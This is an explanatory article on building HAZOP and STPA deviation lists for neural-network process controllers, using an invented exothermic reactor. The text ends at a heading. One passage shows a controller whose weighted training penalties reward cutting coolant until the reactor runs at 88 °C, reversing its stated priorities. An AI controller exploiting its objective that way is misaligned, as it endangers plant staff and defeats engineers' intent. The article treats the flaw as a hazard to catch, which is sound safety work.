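# Deviation lists for neural network process controllers

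## What is a neural network process controller, and what is a deviation list for?

A neural network process controller, or learned controller, is a neural network that sets valves or setpoints in a process plant, such as a refinery, a gas treatment works or a chemical factory. Its builders train it on the plant's past data or in a simulator, and it then makes adjustments that a fixed formula or an operator would otherwise make.

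A deviation list sets out the ways a part of a plant, or a controller, could depart from what its designers intended. Process engineers have written such lists for pipes, pumps and vessels for decades, mostly through hazard and operability studies (HAZOPs). A team goes through the plant part by part, combines prompts such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow or temperature, and asks what could cause each combination and what would result. Somebody has to explain before start-up what protects the plant against each deviation on the list, but quite possibly nobody will ask about one that was left off.

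As of December 2026, no published deviation list specifically for neural process controllers appears to exist. The closest alternatives are proposals for other kinds of learning system, a few general hazard words, and reports of companies trying HAZOP on AI. A team reviewing a learned controller therefore has to assemble its own list, and needs to know where the controller sits in the plant and what counts as an entry.

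### The layers of plant control

The lowest level of control consists of basic loops. Each loop compares a measurement with its setpoint, the value the measurement should have, and moves a valve to reduce the difference. Most use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which calculates the valve move from that difference. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes PID as widely adopted and thoroughly analysed, though normally with no guarantee that its moves are the best available.

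A supervisory controller sits above the loops, reading many measurements at once and giving the loops their setpoints. It usually uses model predictive control, in which a mathematical model predicts the process over a window of time and an optimiser picks the best moves within the constraints, the limits that the process should not cross. Plant staff tend to call this layer advanced process control (APC). Both layers run in or alongside the distributed control system (DCS), the network of control computers that also drives the operators' screens.

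Alarms and trips do a different job. An alarm only tells an operator that a measurement has crossed a limit, so it protects the plant only if the operator responds correctly and in time. A trip is an automatic shutdown by a safety system whose sensors, logic and valves are separate from the controller's. It cuts the feed at its threshold, regardless of which controller or person brought the plant there.

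A learned controller can replace either a basic loop or the supervisory controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) documents attempts at both. If the learned controller replaces a basic loop, it outputs a valve position, and no lower-level controller corrects a bad one. If it replaces the supervisory controller, it outputs a setpoint, and a PID loop still adjusts the valve from moment to moment. The PID loop will smooth over a disturbance in the coolant supply, but it can't correct a badly chosen setpoint, which it will hold as steadily as a good one. A more cautious arrangement, which Devarakonda and colleagues also review, leaves the PID loop in charge of the valve and uses learning only to tune that loop.

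### Historian data and simulators

Every large plant keeps a historian, a database of its past measurements and control moves. The obvious way to train a network is to fit it to those records, but this has two weaknesses. First, the records contain little data from unusual conditions, because a plant mostly runs near a few normal operating points. Second, the records include the effects of feedback control. When a reactor runs hot, its control loop opens the coolant valve, so the records pair high coolant flow with high temperature. A network that only fits this correlation can wrongly predict that more coolant will heat the reactor.

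A simulator avoids the second weakness because the controller can be trained on the effects of its own moves. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the controller receives a numerical reward or penalty after each move and shifts towards moves that score better. Millions of trials require only computing time and carry no risk of overheating a real vessel.

In current industrial practice the two approaches overlap. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a workflow for Yokogawa's controllers in which two years of process history go into a data-driven simulator, and reinforcement learning then takes place inside it. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes a similar sequence for refinery units, with agents that learn by trial and error within a model fitted to years of plant history. If a simulator is fitted to historian data, any number of simulated years still rests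 on the same stretch of real operation, so "trained in a simulator" does not assure a review team that the controller has wide experience. Outside that stretch the simulator's predictions are guesses, and the controller has been trained on them.

The alternative is to build the simulator from physics. In November 2026 Evonik, the German chemical company, described how its Oxeno business had simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models, checked the simulation against real operating data, and trained its networks on the results. Evonik said it did this because historical data covers only a fraction of possible plant states, and some states have never occurred. Simulation covers many more states, but only where the simulator's physics is right.

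A team also has to know whether the controller will keep learning after installation. Most industrial systems arrive fully trained and stay fixed. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, states that assuring a continuously learning system requires showing that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, and that this is probably infeasible in most cases.

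### What current controllers are allowed to do

Learned controllers already run in commercial plants, with very different amounts of authority.

The most ambitious public case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were directly and autonomously controlling the plant's unit for removing acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained and evaluated the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. Early figures showed that the unit used 10 to 15% less amine (the absorbing liquid) and steam, and about 5% less electricity. The announcement does not include the valves involved or the limits on their movement, which a reviewer would want to know first. The algorithm's name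 describes it as a kernel method, and Yokogawa does not call it a neural network. It still belongs with the other cases here because its control rule was learned in training rather than written by an engineer.

An older installation of the same algorithm has a narrower and better-described task. Oil Review Middle East's *yokogawa unveils autonomous control ai service for use with edge controllers* reports that staff at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, now owned by ENEOS Materials, had worked certain control valves by hand because existing control methods could not control them. In a 35-day trial in early 2022, the AI directly controlled two valves on a distillation column, and the plant formally adopted it in 2023. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article from a French news service written by AI agents, adds that the plant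 kept its interlocks and safety instruments and that staff can switch the AI off. The same article reports that the function now runs as a block inside the controller that executes the basic loops, where operators monitor it much as they do a PID loop. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) confirms that the function went on sale on 19 November 2026 as a standard part of the company's main control system.

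In refineries, neural network controllers mostly write setpoints. PTQ (2025) reports a closed-loop optimiser at the American refiner Big West, running on a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter material from gasoline. The optimiser adjusts the heat going into the bottom of the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to the top. The supplier, Imubit, explains in *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* that its controllers write to the existing APC or DCS minute by minute, within limits set by the plant's engineers. Operators can change those limits while the network is running, as Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control* describes. The person who changes the limits is then part of the control system, so a thorough review would cover what happens when that person gets them wrong.

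Evonik's system at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium has no control authority. It shows recommendations on a dashboard, and an operator decides. Honeywell's platform at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi makes automated decisions as well as recommendations, but *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) describes it as a live proof of concept.

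What a controller could do also matters legally in the European Union. Le Fil IA reports that, after the 2026 amendments to the EU's AI Act, a system that only optimises or automates does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. On its reading, whether a block that commands valves is a safety component will depend on each site's risk analysis, and a deviation list is a large part of that analysis.

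### An example reactor

Published accounts of real installations leave out most of the numbers that a review needs, so the worked examples use an invented reactor with made-up figures. The reaction is exothermic (it gives off heat), and the reactor normally runs at 84 °C. An alarm sounds at 89 °C, and a trip cuts the feed at 94 °C. A learned controller can change three quantities, called manipulated variables: the feed rate, the coolant flow, and the preheat temperature of the feed.

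| Manipulated variable | Effect on reactor temperature | Limit on the controller's moves | Temperature if this alone goes to its hotter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | +0.4 °C per 1% more feed | ±10% | 88 °C |
| Coolant flow | +0.4 °C per 1% less coolant | ±10% | 88 °C |
| Feed preheat | +0.6 °C per 1 °C more preheat | ±5 °C | 87 °C |

The formula is T = 84 + 0.4f − 0.4c + 0.6p, where f and c are the percentage changes in feed and coolant and p is the change in preheat, in degrees. The limits are on changes from the normal operating point. No single change within its limit brings T to the alarm level.

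The formula gives the reactor's steady-state temperature, but not how fast the reactor reaches it or whether it overshoots first. It is also linear, whereas in a real exothermic reactor heat speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat, so each further degree of warming comes more easily than the last. The arithmetic is included so that readers can check the arguments, and it is not suitable for design.

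### One ordinary HAZOP entry

Suppose a team reaches the coolant line of this reactor and applies the prompt "less" to flow. The worksheet entry might look like this.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Design intent | Supply enough coolant to hold the reactor at 84 °C |
| Deviation | Less coolant flow: 20% below normal |
| Cause | Partly blocked strainer, or a coolant valve stuck short of its normal opening |
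| Consequence | Reactor settles at 92 °C, with possible damage to product; a loss of 25% brings it to the trip |
| Safeguard | Alarm at 89 °C with operator response; separate trip at 94 °C |

Design intent is what the part is meant to do. The deviation is a departure from that intent, stated without saying why it happened. Causes are the ways the deviation could happen, and there are usually several. The consequence is what the deviation leads to if no safeguard intervenes, a safeguard being anything that could interrupt that sequence. An entry in one column can rule out an entry in another. For example, the temperature loop would normally respond to a rise by opening the coolant valve, but the team cannot claim the loop as a safeguard here because the stuck valve that causes the deviation also disables the loop.

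A deviation is a departure from the design intent, so identifying one requires knowing that intent. The design intent of a coolant line fits in half a sentence, but that of a learned controller may not exist in writing. Adelard observes that current AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, and gives this as one reason their hazard analysis is very difficult.

The training objective is the nearest written substitute for a statement of intent, and it is a poor one. In the general form that Bloor and colleagues give, the goal of training is to find the policy with the lowest expected total cost, subject to two kinds of condition. Each move must lie in a permitted set, and the probability that the process is within its constraints must be at least 1 − δ at every step, where δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is 1% and the controller acts once a minute, the process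 could be outside its constraints for about 14 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, on average, and the controller would still fully meet its objective. Bloor and colleagues also note that a common framework for constrained reinforcement learning satisfies constraints only in expectation, which they call typically insufficient for most engineering systems. A plant manager would not accept either version as a statement of intent, so the review team has to write its own, such as "hold the reactor near 84 °C, never plan to exceed 88 °C, and make no move that an operator could not reverse in time", and then look for departures from it.

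### Candidate items differ in kind

People who worry about learned controllers tend to name the same few concerns: a state absent from the training data, several moves made at once, long running at the edge of a constraint, and output that is plausible but wrong. These are different kinds of things and do not belong in the same column of a deviation list.

A plant state absent from the training data belongs under causes, because it is a condition of the plant that exists before the controller responds. The controller may still act well. Yokogawa defines its autonomous control AI partly by an ability to handle, to a certain extent, situations it has not encountered before. Nobody can fill in the consequence column for "unfamiliar state", because the consequence depends entirely on what the controller does next.

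A joint move, such as less coolant together with more preheat, is a pattern in the controller's output. An engineer can see it in the control record and work out the resulting temperature. It is therefore a deviation, provided that the design intent rules out the combination. The only difficulty is that an ordinary worksheet row covers a change in one quantity at a time.

Constraint riding means running at the edge of a constraint, and how much it matters depends on how long it lasts. A minute at 88 °C matters little, but a month may be a different way of running the plant, which nobody reviewed. It may equally be what the owner paid for. *iAPC Pragmatic AI Driven Process Control and Optimization* (2026), a set of slides from the Thai chemical engineering institute TIChE, lists running higher feed against a constraint among the benefits of AI-driven control. Constraint riding can go in the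 deviation column only if the entry gives a margin and a length of time. Otherwise the team cannot tell whether a given day's operation contains the deviation.

"Plausible but wrong" describes what an observer can tell. The error itself needs its own deviation, such as too little coolant for the present feed. "Plausible" means that an operator looking at the screen sees nothing wrong, so any safeguard that relies on a person noticing the error gets no credit in the safeguard column.

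Listing a condition as a deviation causes problems when somebody writes down the results, even if it does no harm in the meeting. Prompts exist to get experienced people talking, so a prompt that turns up a real hazard has worked, however it is phrased. But safeguards are recorded by row, and if a row has a condition where its deviation should be, people will list safeguards that address no particular deviation, likely including "retrain periodically".

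One night, the example reactor receives a feed grade that the historian has never recorded. The controller cuts coolant by 5% and raises preheat by 4 °C, both well inside their limits. Nobody knows whether the usual gains hold for the new feed, but if they do, the reactor settles at 84 + 2 + 2.4 = 88.4 °C. It stays there until morning, 0.6 °C below the alarm, and the operator sees two modest moves and no warning light. All four of the familiar worries are present. A flat list would record them as separate hazards, but a worksheet puts them in one row, with the unrecorded feed as the cause, the combined move held for a night as the deviation, 88.4 °C as the consequence, and the operator's attention as a safeguard that did not work.

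## Which deviations do HAZOP guide words produce for a learned controller?

HAZOP teams use prompts called guide words. The standard ones come from IEC 61882, the International Electrotechnical Commission's HAZOP guide. The current edition (IEC, 2016) lists seven basic words and four for time and order. The last column below applies them to the coolant pipe of the example reactor.

| Guide word | Meaning in IEC 61882 | On the coolant pipe |
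|---|---|---|
| No, or not | Complete negation of the design intent | No coolant flows |
| More | Quantitative increase | Too much coolant flows |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Too little coolant flows |
| As well as | Qualitative modification or increase | The coolant carries air along with it |
| Part of | Qualitative modification or decrease | The coolant lacks its antifreeze |
| Reverse | Logical opposite of the design intent | Coolant flows backwards |
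| Other than | Complete substitution | Steam fills the pipe |
| Early, late | Relative to the clock time | Coolant starts before or after the planned time |
| Before, after | Relating to order or sequence | Coolant starts after the feed, when it should start first |

Some combinations of guide word and parameter, such as "no temperature", are meaningless, and IEC expects teams to leave some blank. Primatech, a process safety consultancy, maintains that the standard words can generate any conceivable deviation if a team applies them to the right parameters. If so, a learned controller needs no new words. The claim is probably true, but partly because "other than" covers almost anything, and a tired team may still miss an important deviation.

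### From pipes to control signals

*HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) traces HAZOP to 1964, when a division of the British chemical company ICI applied method study, a way of questioning each step of a job, to the design of a phenol plant. ICI tried the full technique on a boiler plant in 1968. Its inventors had in mind large continuous plants running at steady state. Crawley recalls that teams in the 1980s tended to treat batch processes the same way and probably missed many possible outcomes, because each step of a batch needs its own parameters and guide words. A team could easily make the same mistake with a controller, which does most of its work when the plant is not steady.

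Computers brought failures that a study of pipes would not find. For example, no guide word applied to a coolant pipe leads naturally to a program change that nobody told the operators about. The book *Computer Control and Human Error* collects incidents at computer-controlled plants, including data entry errors and unannounced program changes. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, used accident and incident reports at Britain's Health and Safety Executive to argue that plants with computerised control needed more attention to safety.

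ICI responded with a checklist drawn from its own incident records, which it called CHAZOP and applied to new programmable controllers from 1988. The checklist used questions about matters such as power supply and control of code instead of guide words. Other engineers soon reintroduced guide words. In 1993 Burns and Pitblado proposed three linked studies: an ordinary HAZOP of the plant, a study of the control computer that applied "no", "more", "less" and "wrong" to signals and actions, and a study of human factors.

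Software engineers went further and replaced most of the HAZOP guide words. Their method, SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), uses omission, commission, early, late and value, where "commission" means that a system does something nobody asked for. SHARD is still in use, and *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot, widening "value" to cover wrong physical outputs, such as excessive force, as well as wrong data.

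Crawley recounts that the process industry's best-practice guide gained a chapter on computer-controlled processes in its 2008 edition. The IEC now counts an individual signal in a control system as a part that a team can examine. The coolant setpoint that a learned controller writes is such a signal, so the standard method applies to it unchanged.

### The words applied to the coolant setpoint

Suppose the feed to the example reactor rises by 5%. By the formula, this raises the temperature by 2 °C and 5% more coolant offsets the rise, so the correct coolant setpoint is 5% above normal. The learned controller writes the setpoint, and a PID loop holds the coolant flow there. The temperatures below are the reactor's steady-state temperatures if the deviation lasts and nothing else corrects it.

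| Guide word | Deviation in the coolant setpoint | Cause any controller could have | Cause that comes from learning | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No new setpoint arrives, so the PID loop holds the old one | Communication link fails | None | 86 °C |
| More | 10% above normal | Temperature sensor reads high | Operators in the training records overcooled to be safe, and the network copied them | 82 °C |
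| Less | 1% above normal | Temperature sensor reads low | Few training records show high feed, so the network stays near the usual coolant flow | 85.6 °C |
| As well as | 5% above normal, plus random moves of up to 2% either way | Sensor noise passes through to the setpoint | Somebody left the random moves used in training switched on | 83.2 to 84.8 °C |
| Part of | Allows for the extra feed but not for a 3 °C rise in preheat at the same time | Designer left preheat out of the calculation | Preheat hardly varied in the training data | 85.8 °C |
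| Reverse | 5% below normal | Engineer entered the wrong sign | Network learned from the records that more coolant goes with a hotter reactor | 88 °C |
| Other than | 10% below normal, a setpoint that suits low load | Operator loaded the low-load settings | Network mistakes the present readings for low load | 90 °C |
| Early | Correct setpoint, but before the extra feed arrives | Schedule has the wrong time | Network reacts to a tank change that usually preceded extra feed in the records | 82 °C until the feed arrives |
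| Late | Correct setpoint, but long after the extra feed arrives | Control computer is overloaded | Training simulator left out a delay in the real sensor | 86 °C until the setpoint changes |
| Before, after | Controller raises the feed first and the coolant second | Programmer put the steps in the wrong order | Training scored the final temperature and ignored the order | 86 °C between the two moves |

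Every deviation in the table has a possible cause unrelated to learning. A team reviewing a conventional controller would write the same second column. Learning adds possible causes in every row except "no".

Which safeguards work still depends heavily on the cause. For "reverse", if an engineer enters the wrong sign in a PID loop, the loop is wrong everywhere, and the first test on the plant will show it. A network can correctly raise the coolant flow at normal feed but cut it at high feed, so it may pass the same test and fail months later. The error can also compound, because the network cuts the coolant flow again as the reactor warms, until the flow reaches its limit of 10% below normal and the reactor reaches 90 °C, past the alarm.

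Each row for a learned controller therefore needs to name the plant state it applies to, which makes the list much longer. Eleven guide words and three outputs give 33 combinations, and six operating regimes raise that to 198. This count excludes moves that are harmless singly but dangerous together. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) warns of this combinatorial explosion in HAZOP generally. Usually the study leader chooses the worthwhile combinations beforehand, as IEC describes. That works well on a pipe, where an experienced leader knows which combinations are meaningless, but with a network the leader would have to guess which states it handles badly.

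### More than what?

The table contains a correct setpoint only because the example reactor has a formula for calculating it. Real plants seldom have a formula that anyone trusts in every state, and a plant that had one might not need a neural network. Without such a formula, a team that writes "more coolant" has to state what amount it is comparing against.

For a pipe, the design documents specify the intent. For a PID loop, no document lists the right output for each state, but an engineer can calculate it from the loop's measurement, setpoint and tuning. A learned controller's policy, the rule that turns measurements into control actions, exists in full only in the network's weights. If the team accepts the network's own output as the intent, only a hardware or software fault can cause a deviation, and the worksheet will have no rows for bad decisions.

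HAZOP teams had trouble stating intent long before learned controllers. Primatech notes that there is no universal standard for what a statement of intent should contain, and that teams often pick parameters from a checklist instead, which probably causes them to miss scenarios. IEC notes that most written intents cover only basic functions under normal operating conditions. That leaves out start-up, low load and unusual feeds, where a learned controller is likely to have the least data.

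The IEC standard defines design intent as the designer's desired or "specified range of behaviour", so a team can state it without giving a correct value for every state. For the coolant setpoint, the team could specify limits (stay within 10% of normal, and never plan for a reactor temperature above 88 °C), a maximum rate of change (2% a minute) and an order of priorities (temperature first, then throughput, then saving coolant).

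The guide words apply to all of these. "More" applied to the rate gives a setpoint that moves faster than 2% a minute, which a few lines of code can detect in the control record. "Reverse" applied to the priorities gives a controller that lets the reactor warm up to save coolant. Nobody can read priorities from the control record, but the team can add a rule about direction, such as "do not cut coolant while the reactor is above 84 °C and warming". That rule would catch the deviation in the "reverse" row of the table at an early move, well before the reactor reaches 88 °C.

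Priorities need checking against the training objective, because training usually adds up weighted penalties and doesn't enforce a strict order. Suppose the developers gave the controller a penalty of 1 point for each degree above 84 °C and 0.5 points for each 1% of coolant. At normal feed, cutting coolant by 1% warms the reactor by 0.4 °C, which adds 0.4 points for temperature but removes 0.5 for coolant. The best policy under that objective is to cut coolant to its limit and run at 88 °C. The controller would then reverse the written priorities because its training rewarded doing so, and a team could have found this with one line of arithmetic before the first HAZOP session.

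A range also doesn't identify poor choices inside it, and its width determines how many deviations exist. If the intent is to hold the reactor within 1 °C of 84 °C, nine of the ten rows in the table are deviations, but with a tolerance of 3 °C, only "reverse" and "other than" remain. The narrow band would fill the worksheet with harmless deviations, since real reactors often drift by a degree, while the wide band would miss a controller that undercools every time the feed rises. Recording both is probably best, with a breach of the wide band treated as a possible hazard and repeated breaches of the narrow one as a reason to investigate.

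Teams could also compare a controller's behavior with what its user expects. *EHAZOP* (2024), an ethical hazard analysis for an assistive robot, does this for each function and covers cases such as the robot acting earlier than expected. On a plant, the user would be the operator, who can say what to expect in states that no document covers. But owners often buy a learned controller to do better than their operators, so some departures from expectation are improvements. The comparison is more useful for finding moves that would surprise the operator meant to supervise the controller.

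Another option is to keep a written intent and restrict the learning to it. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) start from the operating recipes that many chemical plants already use together with simple linear controllers, and use reinforcement learning to adjust only the parameters of the recipe and of those controllers. They report that this needs much less data than ordinary reinforcement learning, handles constraints better and is easier to interpret. A HAZOP team can then apply "more", "late" and "after" to a recipe step that people can read. However, the controller cannot learn to run the plant in a way that the recipe does not allow.

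### Proposals for new words

Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022) introduced HILLS, the most developed extension of HAZOP to machine learning, in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They argue that machine learning makes conventional HAZOP and its computer variants obsolete, but expect most of the existing guide words to still apply. HILLS divides a system into three levels and applies HAZOP to each.

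At the system level, the analysis works much like an ordinary control HAZOP. At the development lifecycle level, the parts are steps such as data collection, labelling and the choice of hyperparameters (settings that developers fix before training). At the lowest level, each layer is a part in networks of up to five layers, and analysts group layers into blocks in larger networks.

Three old words change their meaning at the lifecycle level. "Less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete structure, definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add five words for the two lower levels:

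| Added word | Meaning in HILLS | Possible use for the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | Simulator has the wrong coolant temperature |
| Invalid | Invalid data, possibly conflicting with other components | Historian and controller use different temperature units |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | Records lack the feed grade |
| Perturbed | An external attacker has altered the data | Intruder edits the historian before training |
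| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Little use if the controller learns from rewards and needs no labels |

Some of this is only partly new. Burns and Pitblado had applied "wrong" to control signals in 1993, and "incomplete" overlaps with the new meaning of "part of". Qi and colleagues acknowledge that choosing guide words is quite subjective and that two experts may use different words for the same cause. This subjectivity is a problem for HILLS, which connects its levels partly by matching words. For example, "no action" at the system level prompts the analysts to check for a link with "no localisation" at the lifecycle level. The matching works only if the analysts chose identical words. Qi and colleagues leave other cases to future work and sketch a probabilistic model of the links, using probabilities that are only illustrative.

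The case study is an underwater vehicle that has to find and enter a dock, and the analysis covers the component that recognises objects in camera images. At the system level, "no action" leads to an erratic path. One cause is missing sensor data, and one suggested remedy is a separate acoustic guidance system. At the lifecycle level, people make mistakes when they label images, and the resulting "wrong label" deviation leads to low accuracy. The same project also uses deep reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, which is much closer to what a process controller does, but the paper omits that part for lack of space.

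The lifecycle level is the most useful one for a plant team because it gives them a methodical way to fill in the column of causes that come from learning. "Less" applied to data collection gives too few records of high feed, which is the learning cause in the "less" row of the coolant table. "Part of" applied to data preparation might reveal that a filter discarded the records of every start-up. These are deviations from how the developers meant to build the controller, but in the plant's worksheet they are causes. Primatech describes novices confusing the two when they list "improper maintenance" as a deviation, although it is the reason a valve was fitted backwards. Qi and colleagues partly guard against this confusion by calling the problems they find at the lower levels latent hazards, which cannot lead directly to an accident.

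Deviations at the level inside the network are less useful. One entry in the case study is "wrong extracting", and a listed cause is an unsuitable kernel size (the width of the image patch that a layer processes at once). Nobody wrote down what any one layer of a trained network should extract, so the lack of a stated intent is an even bigger problem here than at the coolant setpoint. HILLS allows a team to stop once it has dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels, and most plant teams would be right to do so.

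Wiggins and Hume make a simpler proposal in *Artificial Intellegence and Functional Safety*, a set of slides for the 61508 Association, a British industry group concerned with the functional safety standard IEC 61508. They name four hazards of AI: variability (the same input gives different outputs), drift (the output changes over time), interpretability (whether people understand the output) and accuracy (whether the output is correct). These are fine as prompts for discussion, but they don't all belong in the deviation column.

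Variability and drift can go there once the team has decided how much is too much. But a controller with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input, and the plant drifts more often than the controller. As deposits build up on the cooling surfaces, a setpoint that was right in March gives too little cooling in October, although the network has not changed. Accuracy again raises the problem of the correct value. Interpretability concerns whether an operator could notice an error, so it belongs with the safeguards.

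Wiggins and Hume are more helpful on what they call foreseeable misbehaviour. They ask, for example, what happens if a machine spends too long on one section of carpet or repeatedly misses a section. The existing guide words "more" and "part of" would have produced both questions. They also ask whether an AI passes control to a person or another system too slowly or too often. Handover is a separate signal, so it does not appear in the coolant table and needs its own rows. If the reactor is at 88 °C and warming by 0.5 °C a minute when the controller hands over, the operator has two minutes before the alarm.

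Later proposals have moved further from plant control. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses the words "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if" in a 90-minute exercise. The exercise tests how well the people who approve an AI system understand it by having them look for unrecorded weaknesses. "Assumed" might be useful for process controllers too, since a team could ask which sensor readings the network treats as sound. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests that testing the model may produce deviation classes more effectively than adapting guide words. This is plausible for a learned controller, because a test can reveal a state in which the network cuts coolant for a reason nobody in the HAZOP meeting would have thought of.

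No published trial appears to have compared the standard guide words with any of the new ones on the same learned controller. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* says that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field, so the result depends on the expertise of whoever does it. It would not be hard to have two teams examine the same controller with the same planted faults, one using the eleven standard words and the other using the HILLS additions, and count the faults each team finds. Until someone does this, the sensible default is to use the standard words for the controller's outputs and the HILLS words as a checklist of causes.

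Who takes part in a HAZOP may matter more than which guide words the team uses. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) summarises a roundtable that Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) held in October 2024. Participants knew of no UK regulatory framework for judging how safe AI would be in plant control. They named one promising practice, applying a HAZOP approach when deploying AI and involving the software developer, but this demands a high level of engagement from the developer and might be difficult to repeat at scale. They also said that people who understand both AI and process control are particularly hard to find.

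The coolant table shows why the developer is hard to replace. Plant engineers can fill in the deviations, ordinary causes and temperatures, but they are unlikely to know whether preheat varied in the training data, whether the simulator included the sensor's delay, or whether anyone switched off the random moves.

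## What do STPA's categories of unsafe control action add?

In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts start with the commands a controller can give and work out when each would be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, based it on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control, which can happen even when every component works. This suits a learned controller because a network can cut the coolant at the wrong moment without having broken down.

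*Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes four steps in STPA. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback it sends back. Next they go through every command looking for unsafe control actions. Finally they work out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might take an unsafe action or why a safe command might have no effect.

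Suppose the team reviewing the example reactor names two hazards. H-1 is a reactor at or above 89 °C, the alarm level. H-2 is a reactor at or below 78 °C, where the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up.

### The four categories

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table gives one example of each for the coolant setpoint, with temperatures from the reactor's formula.

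| Category | Unsafe control action | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action leads to a hazard | Controller does not raise the coolant setpoint while feed is 10% and preheat 5 °C above normal [H-1] | 91 °C |
| Providing the action leads to a hazard | Controller cuts the coolant setpoint by 10% while feed is 10% above normal [H-1] | 92 °C |
| A potentially safe action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Controller raises the coolant setpoint by 10%, but more than X minutes after feed rises by 10% and preheat by 5 °C [H-1] | Heads for 91 °C until the coolant increases |
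| The action lasts too long or stops too soon | Controller keeps the coolant setpoint 10% above normal after feed has fallen to 10% below normal [H-2] | 76 °C |

The formula can't supply X, so somebody would have to measure or simulate how fast the reactor warms.

Each entry has five parts. In the second row, the source is the controller, the type is "provides", the action is a 10% cut in the coolant setpoint, the context is feed 10% above normal, and the link is to H-1. The context matters most because, as Leveson and Thomas point out, engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context.

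The STPA Handbook warns against two mistakes in particular when writing unsafe control actions. The first is giving the result instead of the context, as in "controller cuts coolant, causing overheating", which leaves out the condition to check. The second is giving the controller's belief as the context, as in "controller cuts coolant when it mistakes high load for low load". The mistaken belief is a cause, so it belongs in the loss scenarios.

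A well-formed entry converts directly into a constraint, such as "the controller must not cut the coolant setpoint by 10% while feed is 10% above normal." A programmer can enforce the constraint without understanding the network.

This avoids much of the trouble that HAZOP teams have with "more than what?", because an STPA team only needs to know whether the reactor reaches a hazard. However, the list then omits a controller that undercools slightly all week and leaves the reactor at 86 °C. The team can include this case by counting poor product or lost performance as a loss, which STPA allows.

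STPA also treats safeguards differently. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a separate trip would probably stop the accident, because analysts assume the worst case. Past accidents support this rule. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) notes that the Bhopal plant had many layers of protection, but people had turned some of them off, including refrigeration. The Texas City refinery had alarms and level sensors that did not work.

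STPA has done well in comparisons. Thomas lists several in *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, including one on a blood gas analyser. An earlier failure mode analysis had found 75 causes of accidents, and a student using STPA found 175 with less effort. In a blind study by the Electric Power Research Institute, only STPA found the scenario behind a real accident. However, Thomas helped to develop STPA, and none of the listed comparisons is with HAZOP or involves a learned controller.

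### A new setpoint every minute

The same tutorial works through an example of a chemical reactor in which a computer opens and closes a water valve and a catalyst valve. One entry is "Computer opens catalyst valve when water valve not open". With on/off valves, the categories are easy to tell apart, because opening a valve is an event that either happens or doesn't.

If a learned controller writes a coolant setpoint every minute, "provided" is true and "not provided" is false unless the computer or the communication link fails. Suppose feed and preheat rise at 10:00, but the setpoint stays at its normal value until 10:20, then rises by 10%. For those twenty minutes, one analyst could correctly record that the controller did not provide extra coolant, another that it provided too little, and a third that it provided the increase too late.

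Leveson and Thomas divide "provided" into three cases for continuous commands: contexts in which the action may never be safe, contexts in which it may be too large or too small, and contexts in which its direction may be wrong. This works, but it brings back "more", "less" and "reverse" under other names, so for a continuous output the categories themselves add little to the HAZOP guide words except an explicit prompt about duration. The requirement to state the context and the link to a hazard are more valuable additions.

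Teams can easily fill in the table without getting much from either. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* (Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez, 2025) analyses a working steel plant in Algeria. The plant's PID controller, which is continuous but not learned, holds the level of molten steel in a mould by changing the speed at which rollers withdraw the solidifying strand. The paper lists 16 unsafe control actions, including one in which the controller increases the speed when the level is "optimal or low", but none specifies how large an increase would be dangerous, or at what level. The duration category is marked "N/A" for all the automatic commands, although a speed increase can go on too long. Several hazard links are also reversed, with failure to prevent an overflow linked to underfilling.

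### Context tables

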